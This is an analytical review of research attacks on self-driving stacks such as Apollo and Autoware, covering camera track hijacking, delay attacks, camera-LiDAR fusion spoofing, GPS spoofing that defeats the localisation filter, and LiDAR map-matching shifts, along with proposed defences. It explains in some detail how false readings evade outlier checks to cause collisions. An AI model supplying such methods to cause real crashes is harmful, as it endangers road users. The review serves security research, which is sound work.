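The attack succeeded in 98.1 per cent of cases on digital video from two datasets, across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames on average. For the physical test, the team filmed a real car with the screen from an approaching vehicle, in 72 combinations of viewing position, light and background, and ran the recordings through Apollo's detector and tracker. The average success rate was 79 per cent. It was highest under cloud (87 per cent) and lower in sunshine (77 per cent), which made the screen look dim, and at night (73 per cent), when the screen caused glare.

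To measure the effect on driving, the team ran Apollo in a simulator, with ten runs per scenario at each of several speeds. They inserted a false track movement modelled on the physical tests instead of showing the patch to the simulated camera, so the simulation measures what Apollo does once the hijack has worked. The paper's abstract reports collisions in 72.5 per cent of runs and needless emergency stops in 96.3 per cent, but its results section gives 72.1 and 82.9 per cent. Neither occurred without the attack.

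Move-out attacks worked better at higher speeds, because the effect often wore off before a slow vehicle reached the car ahead. Move-in attacks worked less well at higher speeds, because a fast vehicle could pass the parked car before that car's false track had moved far enough to trigger braking.

| Attack | Type of tracker | What the attacker must know | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Many objects, matched by overlap | Detector and tracker | Not tested |
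| Muller and colleagues | One object, matched by appearance | Camera's position; a similar public tracker is enough | Not tested in closed loop |
| Ma and colleagues | Many objects, matched by overlap | Detector in full; the tracker's overlap limit | Collisions and stops in simulation |

Ma and colleagues argue that Tesla's software may share the weakness because it remembers objects that are briefly out of view. They infer this from an account of a patent and did not test a commercial car.

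### Checks on a moving track

In the worked example, a shift of 60 pixels a frame moves the track sideways at about 16 metres per second. This is far faster than any car changes lanes, so a limit on sideways speed would reject it. An attacker can spread the shift over more frames to make it look plausible, but the patch then has to work for longer, and the main advantage of hijacking was that it needed only a few frames.

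More elaborate checks on motion have done poorly so far. PercepGuard tests whether an object moves like other members of its class, and ControlLoc evaded it in 98.8 per cent of cases because drifting sideways is normal motion for a car. PhySense, which also considers an object's appearance and its interactions with others, missed 89.2 per cent of the attacks. VOGUES raised false alarms in 95 per cent of harmless cases when it was tracking many objects. A second sensor helped more. In Apollo's fusion, LiDAR often corrected the false position when it was the main sensor, but the attack still succeeded in 76.8 per cent of cases when the camera was the main sensor.

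Ma and colleagues recommend stricter handling of tracks that no longer match any detection. The simplest way is to delete them sooner. With a limit of six missed detections instead of 60, a false track would last 0.2 seconds at 30 frames a second, but a patch that hid a real car for 0.2 seconds would also erase that car's track. A tracker could avoid this trade-off by checking for the pattern a hijack produces, where a track loses its detection just as an untracked object of the same size appears where the track used to be. Ordinary traffic produces similar patterns when one car passes behind another, so this rule would need testing for false alarms.

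Defences that protect the detector would stop many of these attacks, because the false box comes from the detector. The same is true of *F&F Attack* (2023), which surrounds an object with false boxes so that one of them inherits its identity and corrupts its estimated velocity. But in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (2025), an object moves along a path chosen to make the tracker swap identities. Every detection is correct, so protecting the detector would not stop this attack.

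### Delay instead of error

*SlowTrack* (2023), by four members of the ControlLoc team, delays the camera pipeline rather than changing how the stack labels or locates a real object. Even correct information can be dangerous if it arrives late, because a vehicle at 40 km/h travels 28 metres in 2.5 seconds, which is further than the 21-metre stopping distance calculated earlier for that speed.

Trackers are vulnerable to delay because they must match tracks with detections, and the time a standard matching algorithm needs can grow with roughly the cube of their number. Trackers also keep unmatched tracks, which lets false ones accumulate. Earlier delay attacks had slowed only the detector. SlowTrack slowed detection and tracking together, which caused crashes in 95 per cent of simulated runs. The paper did not establish whether the attack works in the physical world, and it left attacks without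 knowledge of the model to future work.

*SlowPerception* (2024) carried out the attack physically, using a projector. Across several stacks and computers, the average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 tracks in memory. No street scene contains that many road users, so counting active tracks would reveal the attack, as would timing the processing of each frame. Neither check would identify which tracks are real. Capping the number of tracks might discard a pedestrian's track, and stopping the vehicle whenever perception ran late would let an attacker immobilise it.

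## Combining cameras and LiDAR to detect objects

Combining cameras and LiDAR should make a stack harder to attack, because a patch that hides a car from the camera does not change how the car reflects laser pulses, and false pulses that add a car to the LiDAR scan do not show up in the image. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes the usual expectation that the stack will check a false LiDAR object against the image, find nothing there and reject the object as noise.

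The argument has two premises, that an attacker must fool every sensor and that the sensors fail independently. If camera and LiDAR each miss a pedestrian 10 per cent of the time, independence means that both miss the same pedestrian 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If the failures have a correlation ρ, the probability is

P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each sensor. With ρ = 0.5 the result is 5.5 per cent, and with ρ = 1 it is 10 per cent, so the second sensor adds nothing. Thick fog raises ρ because it degrades both sensors at once, and an attacker can look for an object that does the same.

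The number of sensors an attacker must fool depends on the rule for combining them. If the stack reports an obstacle whenever either the camera or the LiDAR detects one, the attacker must fool both to hide a pedestrian but only one to create a false pedestrian. Requiring both sensors to agree reverses this. Suppose each sensor independently misses 10 per cent of obstacles and reports a false obstacle 10 per cent of the time. The first rule then gives a miss rate of 1 per cent and a false-obstacle rate of 19 per cent, and the second rule swaps these rates. A majority vote among three such sensors reduces both rates from 10 per cent to 2.8 per cent, but an attacker needs to fool only two of the three.

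### Raw data, features or finished detections

Stacks can combine camera and LiDAR data at different stages. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector and the stack merges the finished detections. Chen describes this layout for industry-grade stacks. The software projects each LiDAR box onto the image and pairs it with a camera box if the two overlap by more than a threshold τ. An object that only one sensor detects stays unpaired, so the disagreement is visible and the designer has to write a rule for it.

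In early fusion, the stack combines the data before any detector runs. It uses the known positions of the two sensors to match each LiDAR point to a camera pixel, then attaches that pixel's visual information to the point. One network then searches the enriched point cloud for objects. If an attacker adds the points of a car above an empty road, those points carry the colour and texture of asphalt. The stack doesn't produce separate detections for each sensor, so there are no conflicting detections for a rule to act on.

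A third design gives each sensor its own network, called an encoder, which turns the data into a map of learned features. Another network merges the maps, often into a view from above, and a detector finds objects in the merged map. Here too, how the system responds when the sensors conflict depends on weights learned in training. The sensors mostly agree in the training data, so the network learns little about how to respond when an attacker makes them disagree.

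*The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) surveys 48 attack studies published from 2019 to 2025 and distinguishes only early and late fusion. According to the survey, early fusion needs more computation and very precise calibration. Late fusion is more modular, but an attacker can deceive each sensor's detector separately.

### One object in front of several sensors

Both sensors observe the same surface. The shape of an object determines how light falls on it in the image and also where the laser beams meet it, so a single shape can cause errors in both detectors. In outline, an attacker who knows both detectors can look for a shape s that will

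minimise E[ C(s, t) + λ · D(s, t) ]

where C and D are the confidence that the camera and LiDAR detectors assign to the object, λ sets the balance between the two aims, and E averages over viewing conditions t, as for the printed patches described earlier. The sum can mislead the search, since a shape that the camera never detects and the LiDAR always does may still score well. Against a stack that accepts either sensor's detection, the attacker needs both values to be low at the same moment.

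Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) built such an object for *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*. Khan and Hasan describe it as 3D-printed and designed to fool both sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan classify the attack as white-box and list Apollo and the simulator LGSVL among the tools used to test it. Because the same object causes both sensors to fail, the failures are not independent and the 1 per cent figure no longer applies.

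*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on radar as well as cameras and LiDAR. It uses an object whose colour pattern misleads the camera, whose surface weakens the radar echo from the vehicle behind it, and whose position misleads the LiDAR detector. All three effects were known from earlier attacks on single sensors. The team tested the attack on a Lincoln MKZ with all three sensors, using drones to hold the objects near the vehicle ahead. Two small objects continuously hid that vehicle.

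The team counted the vehicle as detected if any one sensor detected it, which is the hardest standard for an attacker trying to hide it. Two drones hovering in front of a car would be obvious to anyone nearby, although the team calls the attack stealthy. The drones would also have to hold their positions in moving traffic.

### Sliding a car along the camera's line of sight

An attacker may not need to deceive the camera, because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. An object twice as far away looks half as tall, so a car 1.5 metres high at 20 metres looks as tall as a lorry 3 metres high at 40 metres. A box around an object in the image shows only that the object is somewhere within a frustum, a pyramid of space that widens with distance from the camera.

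*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents the frustum attack. The attacker places false LiDAR points nearer or farther away than a real object, but within its frustum, the region of space covered by the object's bounding box in the camera image. The camera still detects the object in that direction, so its detection seems to confirm the false position.

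The pairing threshold τ limits how far the attacker can shift the car's apparent position. Suppose a real car stands 20 metres ahead and the false LiDAR box has the same physical size and stays centred on it in the image. Moving the box to distance Z scales its width and height in the image by 20/Z, so its overlap with the camera box is (Z/20)² if the false car is nearer and (20/Z)² if it is farther. With τ = 0.5, the stack accepts any distance between about 14 and 28 metres. A vehicle that approaches the stationary car at 40 km/h and plans to stop in 28 metres would still be travelling at about 22 km/h when it reached the real car, if nothing corrected the estimate. Lowering τ to 0.3 widens the range to between about 11 and 37 metres.

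A false object can also survive when the camera detects nothing in that direction. Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Would Trojans Do?*, explain why with the score that many trackers keep for each track. The score L is the logarithm of the odds that the object is real. A detection that fits the track's expected motion raises L, and a missing detection from a sensor changes it by

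ln(1 − P)

where P is the probability that the sensor would detect a real object. If P is 0.9 for the camera, each frame without a camera detection costs about 2.3 points. Suppose false LiDAR points that move like a real car earn 3 points per frame. The score then grows by 0.7 a frame, and after five frames from even odds the tracker puts the probability that the car is real at 97 per cent. With P at 0.99, each missing detection would cost 4.6 points and the false track would fade. But the same setting would also make the tracker quick to drop a real pedestrian whom the camera misses in the dark.

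Hallyburton and colleagues found that LiDAR has more influence than the camera in EagerMOT, a tracker that combines detections from both. Random errors of about 100 pixels in the camera bounding boxes barely changed the tracker's performance, while errors of half a metre in the LiDAR bounding boxes clearly harmed it. Using LiDAR alone, the tracker came within 8.5 per cent of its performance with both sensors.

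They then ran Apollo 7.0 with camera-LiDAR fusion in the simulator CARLA and altered only the LiDAR data. A false object made the vehicle brake hard on a clear road. In another run, old scans played back in reverse order made the vehicle crash into a stopped car that was visible in the camera images. These are case studies without success rates, and they assume that the attacker already controls the LiDAR's output, for example through a malicious component added during manufacture. Such an attacker can alter the measured distances more freely than someone with a laser at the roadside.

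### When disagreement has two explanations

The team also tested two defences on 36 KITTI scenes and 135 from another public dataset, nuScenes. The first keeps a separate track score for each sensor and rejects a track if the scores differ too much. It reduced the success rate of false-object attacks to under 20 per cent. However, it can fail against the frustum attack because the camera keeps detecting the real car and the two scores stay close.

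In the second defence, a network also estimates a car's distance from its size and surroundings in the camera image. The stack tracks camera and LiDAR objects separately in 3D, and fusion then compares the tracks. A false car at 10 metres therefore conflicts with a camera track at 20 metres. The camera estimate is rough, since a 10 per cent error in the assumed height of a car gives a 10 per cent error in its distance, but a large shift is still detectable. The defence brought safety-critical incidents below 5 per cent for all the attacks tested. Without an attack, it missed somewhat more real objects than the other designs.

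Neither defence distinguishes a false object added to one sensor's data from a real object removed from the other's, because in both cases only one sensor detects the object. Both defences always treat the object as false and delete it, so they help an attacker who has removed a real pedestrian from the LiDAR data. Hallyburton and colleagues found that real objects still went missing under attack with both designs. A planner could treat such an object as real and slow down, but then anyone who could fool one sensor could stop the vehicle.

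### Sensors out of step

Fusion also requires the image and the scan to show the same moment. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues present DejaVu, an attack that delays genuine data from one sensor while keeping the timestamps plausible, so the stack combines a current image with an old scan. Checks for spoofed points or adversarial patches find nothing because each reading is real.

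The team added delays to recorded drives and tested two detectors that fuse sensor data inside a neural network, MVXNet and BEVFusion, and a tracker that uses fused data, MMF-JDT. The table shows accuracy for cars after a delay of one frame. The detectors' score is mean average precision and the tracker's is multi-object tracking accuracy, both with a maximum of 100.

| System | No delay | Camera late | LiDAR late | Both late |
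|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| BEVFusion | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT | 82.1 | 72.4 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

MVXNet took its object positions almost entirely from LiDAR. Its score was still 84.0 when the camera was five frames late, and a current image did not correct an old scan. In one scene, it reported a pedestrian who was in the delayed scan but no longer in the image. BEVFusion made some use of the camera, since its score with a late scan was 30.5 when the image was current and 9.6 when it was not.

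The score that fell from 84.1 to 9.7 counts a car as missed if its box is in the wrong place, so the detector may still have been detecting cars. KITTI's LiDAR makes about ten scans a second, so a scan that is one frame late is a tenth of a second old. At 50 km/h the vehicle travels 1.4 metres in that time, so a parked car appears 1.4 metres from its current position relative to the vehicle. If the parked car is 4 metres long, its old and new boxes overlap by (4 − 1.4) / (4 + 1.4) ≈ 0.48, which fails a test that requires, say, 0.7. A planner might still brake correctly for a car whose position is wrong by 1.4 metres. The BEVFusion result is also odd because its score stayed at about 30.5 whether the scan was one frame late or five, although objects keep moving during a longer delay.

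The tracker depended more on the camera. Delaying the camera by three frames cut the tracker's accuracy from 82.1 to 22.1 and raised the number of times it confused one car with another from 10 to 78. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that images help a tracker recognise the same car again because they contain more texture than sparse LiDAR points. When both sensors were five frames late, accuracy was still 80.9, so this test appears to measure the effect of mismatched sensors rather than of late results. On a road, late results would matter too, as they did with SlowTrack.

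DejaVu requires access to the network inside the vehicle, through a compromised component or a physical connection, and knowledge of how the stack handles its sensor data. An attacker with this access could often tamper with other messages too, as Hong and colleagues did with Apollo. DejaVu was tested on a small laboratory network and in simulation, but not on a physical vehicle. On the laboratory network, false time labels made standard software pair the wrong images and scans. In simulation with Autoware, delayed scans led to a head-on collision with an oncoming lorry in one run and to braking for a vehicle that had already passed in another. The simulated vehicle had three LiDARs and used its only camera for traffic lights, so these runs show the effect of old LiDAR data but do not test camera-LiDAR fusion of objects.

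Signing the timestamps would make the attack harder, as would checking that the motion between scans matches the vehicle's own speed. If parked cars appear to approach in the scans while the wheels are still, some of the data are old. Shahriar and colleagues also propose a fusion method that estimates the delay between sensors and gives late data less weight.

It would be a mistake to conclude from MVXNet that learned fusion makes camera attacks harmless. In *Fusion Is Not Enough* (2024), Cheng, Choi and colleagues attacked fused 3D detectors through a single sensor, which the survey by Khan, Islam and Hasan lists as the camera. A delayed image still contains ordinary roads and cars, so it changes the features only in ordinary ways. A white-box attacker can compute which change in the features moves the output most. To a first approximation,

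change in output ≈ g · Δ

where g is the output's sensitivity to each camera feature and Δ is the change in those features. Even if most entries of g are small, an attacker can concentrate Δ on the large ones, which an accidental delay has no reason to do. The LiDAR data can be correct throughout, because the same network processes both sets of features and has no separate LiDAR answer to fall back on.

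### Two false readings that match

Khan and Hasan propose an attack that makes the camera and LiDAR agree on an object that does not exist. One device projects a false pedestrian for the camera, and another adds matching points to the LiDAR data. The attacker stands outside the vehicle within sight of its sensors and does not know the detector's internals, but has to estimate how the camera and LiDAR are aligned.

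Khan and Hasan edited KITTI recordings instead of building the devices. They pasted a car or pedestrian into the image and added the corresponding points to the scan, placing the object 20 to 40 metres ahead of the vehicle. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported the right kind of object in the right place with a confidence above 0.5. Attacks succeeded in 176 of 200 scenes with a false car and 166 of 200 with a false pedestrian, or 85.5 per cent overall. The mean confidence was 0.75 for the cars and 0.56 for the pedestrians.

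It is doubtful that agreement between the sensors produced this result. The detector was PointPillars, which other experiments have used with LiDAR alone, although Khan and Hasan describe their version as part of an early-fusion system. They did not report how often the false points fooled it when the pasted image was absent or in the wrong place. Sun and colleagues had fooled PointPillars more than 80 per cent of the time using only false LiDAR points. The 85.5 per cent figure may therefore reflect the same weakness. A convincing test would use a detector shown to use camera data and compare four conditions: false points alone, the pasted image alone, both aligned, and both misaligned.

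A consistency check rejects only readings that disagree, so two well-matched false readings pass it. Such readings are hard to produce in practice. Khan, Islam and Hasan point out that infrared light weakens with distance and in sunlight, that car cameras filter much of it out, and that too strong a beam saturates the image sensor instead of creating a false image of a pedestrian. Both false signals also have to reach the moving vehicle within tens of milliseconds of each other.

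### What fusion costs the attacker

There are still few experiments on these questions. Only seven of the 48 studies in the survey attack fusion, and two of those target the vehicle's estimate of its own position rather than its detection of surrounding objects. Only 15 of the 48 include real-world tests. Khan, Islam and Hasan attribute this partly to cost, since a coordinated attack needs equipment for several sensors, and partly to a belief that redundancy is secure in itself. Researchers who demonstrate an attack on one sensor often recommend fusion as the remedy without testing it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 500 papers on robots and vehicles, also lists fragile fusion among the field's overlooked problems.

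Fusion has made some attacks harder, especially attacks on the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues found that camera-only attacks had minimal effect on safety in the systems they studied, because those systems took an object's position from LiDAR. When Ma and colleagues hijacked camera tracks in Apollo, LiDAR often corrected the false position if LiDAR was the main sensor. The frustum attack also restricts the attacker more than plain LiDAR spoofing does, since the false points must lie in the direction of something the camera already detects.

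This protection depends on the same reliance on LiDAR that makes LiDAR attacks so damaging. Giving the camera more weight would limit the effect of false LiDAR points, but would also give printed patches and projected pedestrians more influence over where the vehicle brakes.

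## Finding the vehicle's own position

Level 4 stacks such as Apollo find their lane by looking up their estimated position on a detailed map, and the controller steers towards the lane centre stored there. Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, point out that the perception module in such stacks only detects obstacles, so localisation alone has to keep the vehicle on the road. If the position estimate is wrong, the vehicle can cross into the oncoming lane even with a perfect obstacle detector.

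An error in the estimated position sends the car off course in the opposite direction. If the estimate is one metre to the right of the true position, the controller steers left until the estimate is at the lane centre, which leaves the car one metre left of the centre. Safe driving therefore requires an estimate that is accurate to within decimetres, even when one of its sources gives false data.

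### How much error a lane allows

In a lane 2.7 metres wide, a centred car 2.1 metres wide has 0.30 metres to spare on each side. Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, used US road standards and vehicle dimensions to derive limits on position error. On local streets, a passenger car's sideways error must never exceed 0.29 metres and must stay within 0.10 metres 95 per cent of the time. On freeways, the limits are 0.57 and 0.20 metres.

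*Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) argues that error limits based on road geometry alone are far too restrictive for real use, and that the penalty for crossing a line should also depend on the gap available in the next lane. This is reasonable, since drifting over the line is less dangerous beside an empty lane than beside a lorry. But the two standards differ by decimetres, and attacks on localisation produce errors of up to several metres, which are too large under either.

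### Three sources of position

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion*, describe the method Baidu developed for Apollo. It combines three sources with different weaknesses:

- **Satellite positioning.** A receiver on its own is wrong by about 10 metres, because of errors in the satellites' orbits and clocks and delays in the atmosphere. Corrections from a reference station at a known point reduce this to centimetres, but buildings and trees can still block or reflect the signals.
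- **LiDAR map matching.** The stored map records the ground's height and laser reflectivity, and the software tries many horizontal offsets to find where the current scan fits it best. Bad weather or a rebuilt road can spoil the match.
- **Inertial data.** The inertial unit takes 200 measurements a second and needs no outside signal. Its small errors add up, however, so a position computed from it alone drifts.

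On 48 kilometres of ordinary roads, the combined system had a root-mean-square error of 5.4 centimetres and a largest error of 55 centimetres. With only LiDAR and inertial data, the figures were 7.5 and 56 centimetres. Satellite positioning thus added little accuracy on these roads, but it exposes the system to attack. Baidu still needed satellite data to keep the estimate correct where the road has changed since it was mapped, as Wan and colleagues show in one example.

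### How uncertainty lets a false reading in

A Kalman filter, the method that trackers use to follow objects, merges the three sources. Apollo's filter also estimates velocity, orientation and sensor errors, but one dimension is enough to show the weakness. Let x be the estimated sideways position and P its variance, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. Inertial data update x as the car moves, and P grows a little at each step. When a satellite or LiDAR reading z arrives with variance R, the filter computes

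K = P / (P + R)

new x = x + K(z − x)

new P = (1 − K)P

As in tracking, a higher gain K makes the estimate follow each new reading more closely. K rises with the uncertainty of the estimate and falls with the uncertainty of the reading.

Before each update, the filter tests whether the reading is an outlier. A three-sigma test accepts it only if

|z − x| ≤ 3√(P + R)

One false reading can move the estimate by at most K times this limit, or 3P/√(P + R). Suppose an attacker sends false satellite readings with R = 0.01 m², a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The table compares a confident filter with an uncertain one.

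| | Confident filter | Uncertain filter |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the estimate, P | 0.0001 m² | 0.04 m² |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 1 cm | 20 cm |
| Gain, K | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Largest accepted false reading | 0.30 m | 0.67 m |
| Resulting shift of the estimate | 3 mm | 0.54 m |

Greater uncertainty in the position estimate helps the attacker because it widens the outlier test and raises the gain, which is the weight given to a new reading. The accepted error only about doubles, but the resulting shift in estimated position becomes about 180 times as large. A stricter test would reduce the shifts at low and high uncertainty by the same proportion, but it would also reject more genuine readings.

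After accepting the false reading, the filter can reject a correct one. The update has lowered P from 0.04 to 0.008 m² because the filter treats the false reading as genuine. Suppose a correct LiDAR reading now arrives, also with R = 0.01 m². It lies 0.54 metres from the estimate, but the test now accepts a difference of at most 3√0.018 ≈ 0.40 metres, so the filter rejects the reading as an outlier. Shen and colleagues observed this in Apollo and call it the take-over effect. Once the filter rejects the LiDAR, the false satellite readings control the estimate and can move it as far as the attacker wants.

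### FusionRipper

Before designing an attack, Shen and colleagues measured how far satellite spoofing could move Apollo's estimate of its position. They took a four-minute recording that Apollo's developers had made in Sunnyvale and searched each ten-second window for the false readings that would move the estimate furthest. In 76 per cent of the windows, no sequence they tried moved it by as much as 0.895 metres, the distance needed to leave a local road. Apollo receives five LiDAR readings for every satellite reading, and these usually corrected each small shift before the next false reading arrived.

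In 14 per cent of the windows, however, the error grew exponentially and passed 2 metres. On a simulated drive without sensor noise, it never exceeded 7.6 centimetres. The team traced the difference mainly to uncertainty in the filter's own estimate and in the LiDAR match. This uncertainty comes from ordinary noise and matching errors, so an attacker cannot choose when it occurs.

An attacker cannot observe the filter's uncertainty directly, but can infer it from how the car drives. The team's attack, FusionRipper, is carried out from a vehicle following the victim and has two phases. The first phase adds a small constant offset to the victim's satellite position. If the filter's uncertainty is low, it largely suppresses the offset and the car stays near the lane centre. If the car drifts noticeably, the uncertainty is probably high, and the second phase increases the offset with each reading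 to trigger the take-over effect. The attacker has to measure the victim's position precisely while driving, which the team assumes is possible with a self-driving car's sensors.

Shen and colleagues tested the attack on six recordings, the one from Apollo and five from KAIST Complex Urban, a public driving dataset. They started an attack at every satellite reading and counted it as successful if it produced the required error within two minutes. With the best settings for each recording, at least 97 per cent of attacks would have taken the car off the road, and at least 91 per cent would have taken it into the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took about half a minute on average. Both phases were needed for these success rates. On the Apollo recording, the first phase alone would have taken the car off the road in 14.1 per cent of attacks, and the second alone in 10.1 per cent.

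These rates are for an attacker who knows the best settings, which differed for every recording. When the team chose the settings on four KAIST recordings and tested them on the fifth, the average rates were 84.2 per cent for leaving the road and 80.7 per cent for entering the oncoming lane. The KAIST recordings had no suitable LiDAR map, so the team assumed that LiDAR matching always gave the correct position, which made the attack harder.

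The team also ran the complete Apollo 5.0 stack in a simulator, because the recordings could not show how the car would respond to a wrong estimate of its position. In the simulator, the car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another.

Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one available for the study. The study also tested two filters from general robotics, and even random false readings took the car off the road more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for Apollo. But those two filters had errors of one to two metres without any attack, so their results are weak evidence about the closed systems of other robotaxi companies.

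### Spoofing a car as it accelerates

Shen and colleagues found no significant link between the take-over effect and the inertial measurements. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *The Ghost Navigator*, arguing that earlier analyses covered too little variation in vehicle motion. The filter uses measured acceleration to predict how an orientation error will lead to errors in velocity and then position. In noise-free simulations, stronger acceleration raised the filter's gain for satellite readings, and a constant false offset caused larger errors at higher speeds.

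Their attack therefore begins when the car pulls away from a stop, accelerates out of a turn or cruises at speed, and it does not need FusionRipper's first phase. The table compares the two attacks on Apollo's fusion module, with simulated errors in the spoofed signal.

| Attack | Leaves the road | Mean time | Enters the oncoming lane | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Ghost Navigator | 82.0% | 16.6 s | 73.5% | 21.8 s |
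| FusionRipper | 59.5% | 20.2 s | 45.5% | 24.5 s |

The new attack was also more predictable. Its time to leave the road had a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds, against 12.3 for FusionRipper.

The test conditions may partly explain the gap in success rates. Shen and colleagues had measured success rates of 84.3 and 74.2 per cent for FusionRipper with position errors three times the normal size, slightly higher than the new attack achieved here. Zhang and colleagues added a reaction delay to their error model, which may account for some of the difference. Their recording also contained only three periods of acceleration and three of cruising, which is a narrow basis for a general claim about motion.

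The finding is still relevant to current software because, according to Zhang and colleagues, Apollo has used this fusion module from version 2.0 through 10.0. They also tested the attack on a real vehicle, a small self-driving chassis running Apollo 6.0 on a closed road, and the vehicle hit the kerb both on a straight and in a turn. It drove at only 1 to 4 metres per second (up to 14 km/h), so the test did not confirm the claim about high-speed cruising.

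### Satellite spoofing outside the simulator

Neither team sent false satellite signals to a self-driving vehicle. Shen and colleagues cite cost and legal restrictions as the reasons, and Zhang and colleagues inserted the false positions in software for legal reasons. Their experiments show what happens after a receiver accepts a false position, but not whether an attacker could keep control of the receiver on a moving car.

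Civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a receiver can lock on to a stronger fake signal. Shen and colleagues cite demonstrations on phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars, and an earlier experiment with real cars in which the attacker followed the victim. The large-scale cases they cite come from shipping. One investigation found 9,883 spoofing events in Russia since 2016 that affected the systems of 1,311 civilian vessels.

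The Tesla demonstrations show that spoofing can affect the satellite receiver of a production car, but not that it would push the car out of its lane, because Tesla's Autopilot finds the lane lines with a camera and a driver supervises it. A Level 4 vehicle that follows a map is more exposed to a false position, but its fusion filter can reject the false signal. An attack on such a vehicle would have to both spoof the receiver and get the false position past the filter, and none of these studies demonstrated the two together on a real road.

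### Moving the LiDAR match along the road

LiDAR matching is the main obstacle to satellite spoofing, but attackers can target it directly. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), LiDAR spoofing caused position errors of at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane. *WIP: Understanding the Mechanisms Behind NDT-Based Localization Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Driving* (Tanaka, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) examines why matching fails and how the resulting error affects driving.

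They studied the normal distributions transform, or NDT, a matching method available in both Autoware and Apollo. It divides the map into boxes and describes the points in each box by their mean position and spread. For a possible vehicle position p, the software places the scan on the map and computes a score. In simplified form,

score(p) = Σ exp(−e² / 2σ²)

where e is the distance from a scan point to the mean of a nearby map box, σ is the spread of that box, and the sum runs over the scan points. The software adjusts p until the score stops improving.

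A scan point with no map box nearby adds nothing to the score, so a false wall in the middle of the road has no effect. But if an attacker starts a false wall where the map has a real one and then moves it slowly along the road, the best-scoring position moves with it. Each search starts from the previous estimate, so small errors accumulate, and a large error can persist after the attack stops.

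Tanaka and colleagues tested this with Autoware in a simulator, using a vehicle waiting at a traffic light. The table gives the largest position error, averaged over five trials. The number of points is the number left after Autoware thinned the scan.

| Scene | False points / all points | LiDAR matching alone | With inertial and speed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre with tall buildings | 72 / 592 | 9.0 m | 7.0 m |
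| Street with low buildings | 28 / 306 | 23.9 m | 7.1 m |
| Country road with a cottage | 5 / 305 | 13.4 m | 12.3 m |
| Country road with two poles | 6 / 297 | 8.7 m | 8.7 m |

The paper's headline error of 23 metres applies to matching alone. With the other sensors included, the errors were between 7.0 and 12.3 metres, mostly along the road. Very few points were enough on the country roads, probably because kerbs look the same all along a straight road, so only a cottage or a pole fixes how far along it the vehicle is. A parked truck can help the attacker by hiding other landmarks. When the team placed a building beside the two poles, the attack became difficult, but a truck in front of the building brought the error back up to 8.8 metres.

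Autoware rejects matches with very low scores, which limited the errors but did not prevent them. The fused position moved by at least 7 metres even though the vehicle was standing still and its speed reading was accurate. Holding the position fixed while the wheels are still would prevent this error, but not one that develops while the vehicle is moving. Tanaka and colleagues suggest giving the LiDAR match less weight when it appears unreliable, and matching separate parts of the scan to see whether they disagree.

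In two further simulations, the vehicle drove through a junction with left-hand traffic. An error of 4.9 metres placed it too far ahead on the map, so it turned right too early and entered the oncoming lane. When it turned left, an error of 6.4 metres took it onto the pavement, where it detected a guardrail and plants as obstacles and stopped. Both times it also failed to stop at the line before the traffic light, because its estimated position was already past the line.

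All of this happened in simulation. The false points covered 20 to 31 degrees of the sensor's view. Laser spoofing has reached 83 degrees, well beyond that range, but that result came from the VLP-16, the ageing sensor that the simulation also used. Moving a real 40-metre wall along a street is impractical, as the team acknowledges, but moving a pole might be feasible.

### Checking the position against lane lines

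A camera can measure how far a car is from the lane lines without using satellites or a map. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, use this to check the fused position. Their defence, LD3, calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from the fused position on the map (D₁) and once from the camera (D₂). With each new camera result, it updates a running total:

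S = max(0, previous S + |D₁ − D₂| − b)

The allowance b lets small everyday differences fade out, while a lasting difference accumulates until S passes an alarm threshold. If b is 0.2 metres, the threshold is 3 metres and the two distances differ by 0.5 metres, each result adds 0.3 metres to S. The alarm sounds after 11 results, or just over half a second at 20 results a second.

After an alarm, the vehicle brakes to a stop in its lane at 4 m/s². From 26.3 metres per second, the average speed on one of the test highways, this takes about 6.6 seconds and 86 metres. The vehicle still needs to steer during that time. Because LD3 cannot determine with certainty which of the two measurements is false, it combines them and gives less weight to whichever shows the larger deviations from the lane centre.

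Shen and colleagues tested LD3 against 562 FusionRipper attacks on recorded drives, some on snowy roads. LD3 detected every attack before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms. An older method that predicts the vehicle's motion from its control commands did little better than random guessing. When the researchers calculated how the car would stop, it always stayed in its lane. LD3 also safely stopped a simulated car and a full-size test chassis.

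The perfect scores call for some caution because the 562 attacks came from only four recorded drives and began at successive moments, so many overlap. The cars in the recordings had driven normally, and the team calculated what the camera would have measured under attack. Four drives without a false alarm are also too few to show how often a fleet would stop needlessly over months of driving.

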